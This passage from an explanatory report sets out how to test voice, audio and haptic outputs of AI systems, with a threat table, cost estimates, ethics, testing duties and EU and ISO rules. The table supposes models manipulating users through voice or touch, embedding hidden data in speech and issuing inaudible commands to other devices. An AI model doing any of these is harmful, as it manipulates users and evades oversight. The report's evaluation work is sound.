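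| A voice makes users dependent on it | Study over several weeks, with text and no-AI groups | Dependence, loneliness and time with other people | Limited; small differences between voice and text |
| A model uses the wrong voice or makes stray sounds | Automatic detectors on many recordings | Failures caught and false alarms | Strong; OpenAI has reported both in its own models |
| Speech too faint to notice influences people | Detection test, then a randomised study of behaviour | Guesses above chance and change in behaviour | Weak; the tape experiments found no effect |
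| A sound triggers another device | Playback near a range of devices | Commands carried out | Strong for television and deliberate attacks; no known case of a model doing it with an inaudible command |
| Speech carries hidden data | Frequency check and comparison with reference recordings | Unexplained differences and false alarms | Strong for marks that people add; no publicly known case of a voice model doing it unasked |
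| Vibration or touch steers a decision | Randomised trial with and without the touch | Purchases, refusals or effort | Moderate for simple devices; untested for AI that adapts touch in order to persuade |
| Force, heat or muscle stimulation causes injury | Extreme commands to the device with nobody attached | Peak force, current or temperature | Strong for the physical hazard; little evidence about AI control |
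| Several outputs have a greater effect together | Trial of each output alone, together and absent | Effect beyond the sum of the parts | Strong for perception; weak for persuasion |

### Cost, ethics and priorities

Tests with people are slow and expensive, as Huo and colleagues point out. However, much of the suite would need few listeners. Software can check every recording for stray frequencies and wrong voices. If the 2,995 clips in the example last ten seconds each, one person could hear them all in just over eight hours:

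2,995 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3

A judge with a 1% false alarm rate would further reduce the number of clips people have to check, to about 33. These would include about 30 ordinary clips flagged by mistake and most of the three or so real threats. Listener studies cost much more, so a developer could save them for major changes to a voice or for products that sell things or offer companionship.

Audio judges are too weak to approve a product on their own, but developers still need to test the audio as well as the transcripts, because even a perfect text judge can't detect a tone that the transcript omits. Developers can also use simple measurements now and apply better judges to the same recordings later.

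Ethics limits what researchers can test on people, because a successful experiment might persuade someone to buy a bad product or make them lonelier. Researchers can reduce the risk by using invented products and small sums of money, excluding especially vulnerable people, and explaining any deception afterwards. They can also stop a long study early if participants are doing badly. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of mental-health conversations by using scripts instead of real users. That approach shows what a model does, but not how a distressed person would react.

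The words of a reply can pass every text test while the voice frightens a child, and text tests don't measure the force an exoskeleton applies. The strongest objection to testing these other outputs is that words cause most of the known harm, so a developer with a small budget should test words first. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the existing text tests, automatically check recordings from every voice model, and require studies of people only where a product gives a specific reason for concern.

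### Who should test what

A model's developer and the maker of a device can each test things the other can't. The developer can examine thousands of outputs before release and knows which watermarks they contain. The device maker knows how loud the speaker is, how hard the motor pushes and which outputs users will experience together. A third company may write the system prompt and choose the voice.

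Under one proposal, the developer would test the model's range of voices and tones and give others a set of reference recordings. The device maker would set physical limits, keep the actuator records and run the combined trials. The company that writes the prompt would test its own version, because an instruction to increase sales can change a voice the developer had found safe. The developer would tell the others when it updates the model so they could repeat their tests.

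Existing standards cover parts of this work. Part 940 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2017) describes methods for evaluating haptic devices and a procedure for testing their usability. ISO reviewed it in 2023 and kept it in force. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to devices such as vibrating phones and belts. An earlier part, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2011), defines the terms that testers use for touch.

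Usability tests and ordinary listening tests can miss manipulation. A usability test could show that people notice and understand a phone's vibration, even if the vibration is meant to discourage them from cancelling a subscription. In ordinary listening tests, people rate the quality of speech, and a manipulative voice may get excellent ratings.

In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI covers manipulation more directly. It offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers under its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

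- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

The last of these gives a developer a reason to run listener studies, because a text persuasion test can't measure what a voice adds. But the European Commission says the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, and the chapter itself applies to those models "and not AI systems". A company that builds a talking headset around someone else's model would therefore normally fall outside the chapter, although the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation would still apply to it.

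The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.
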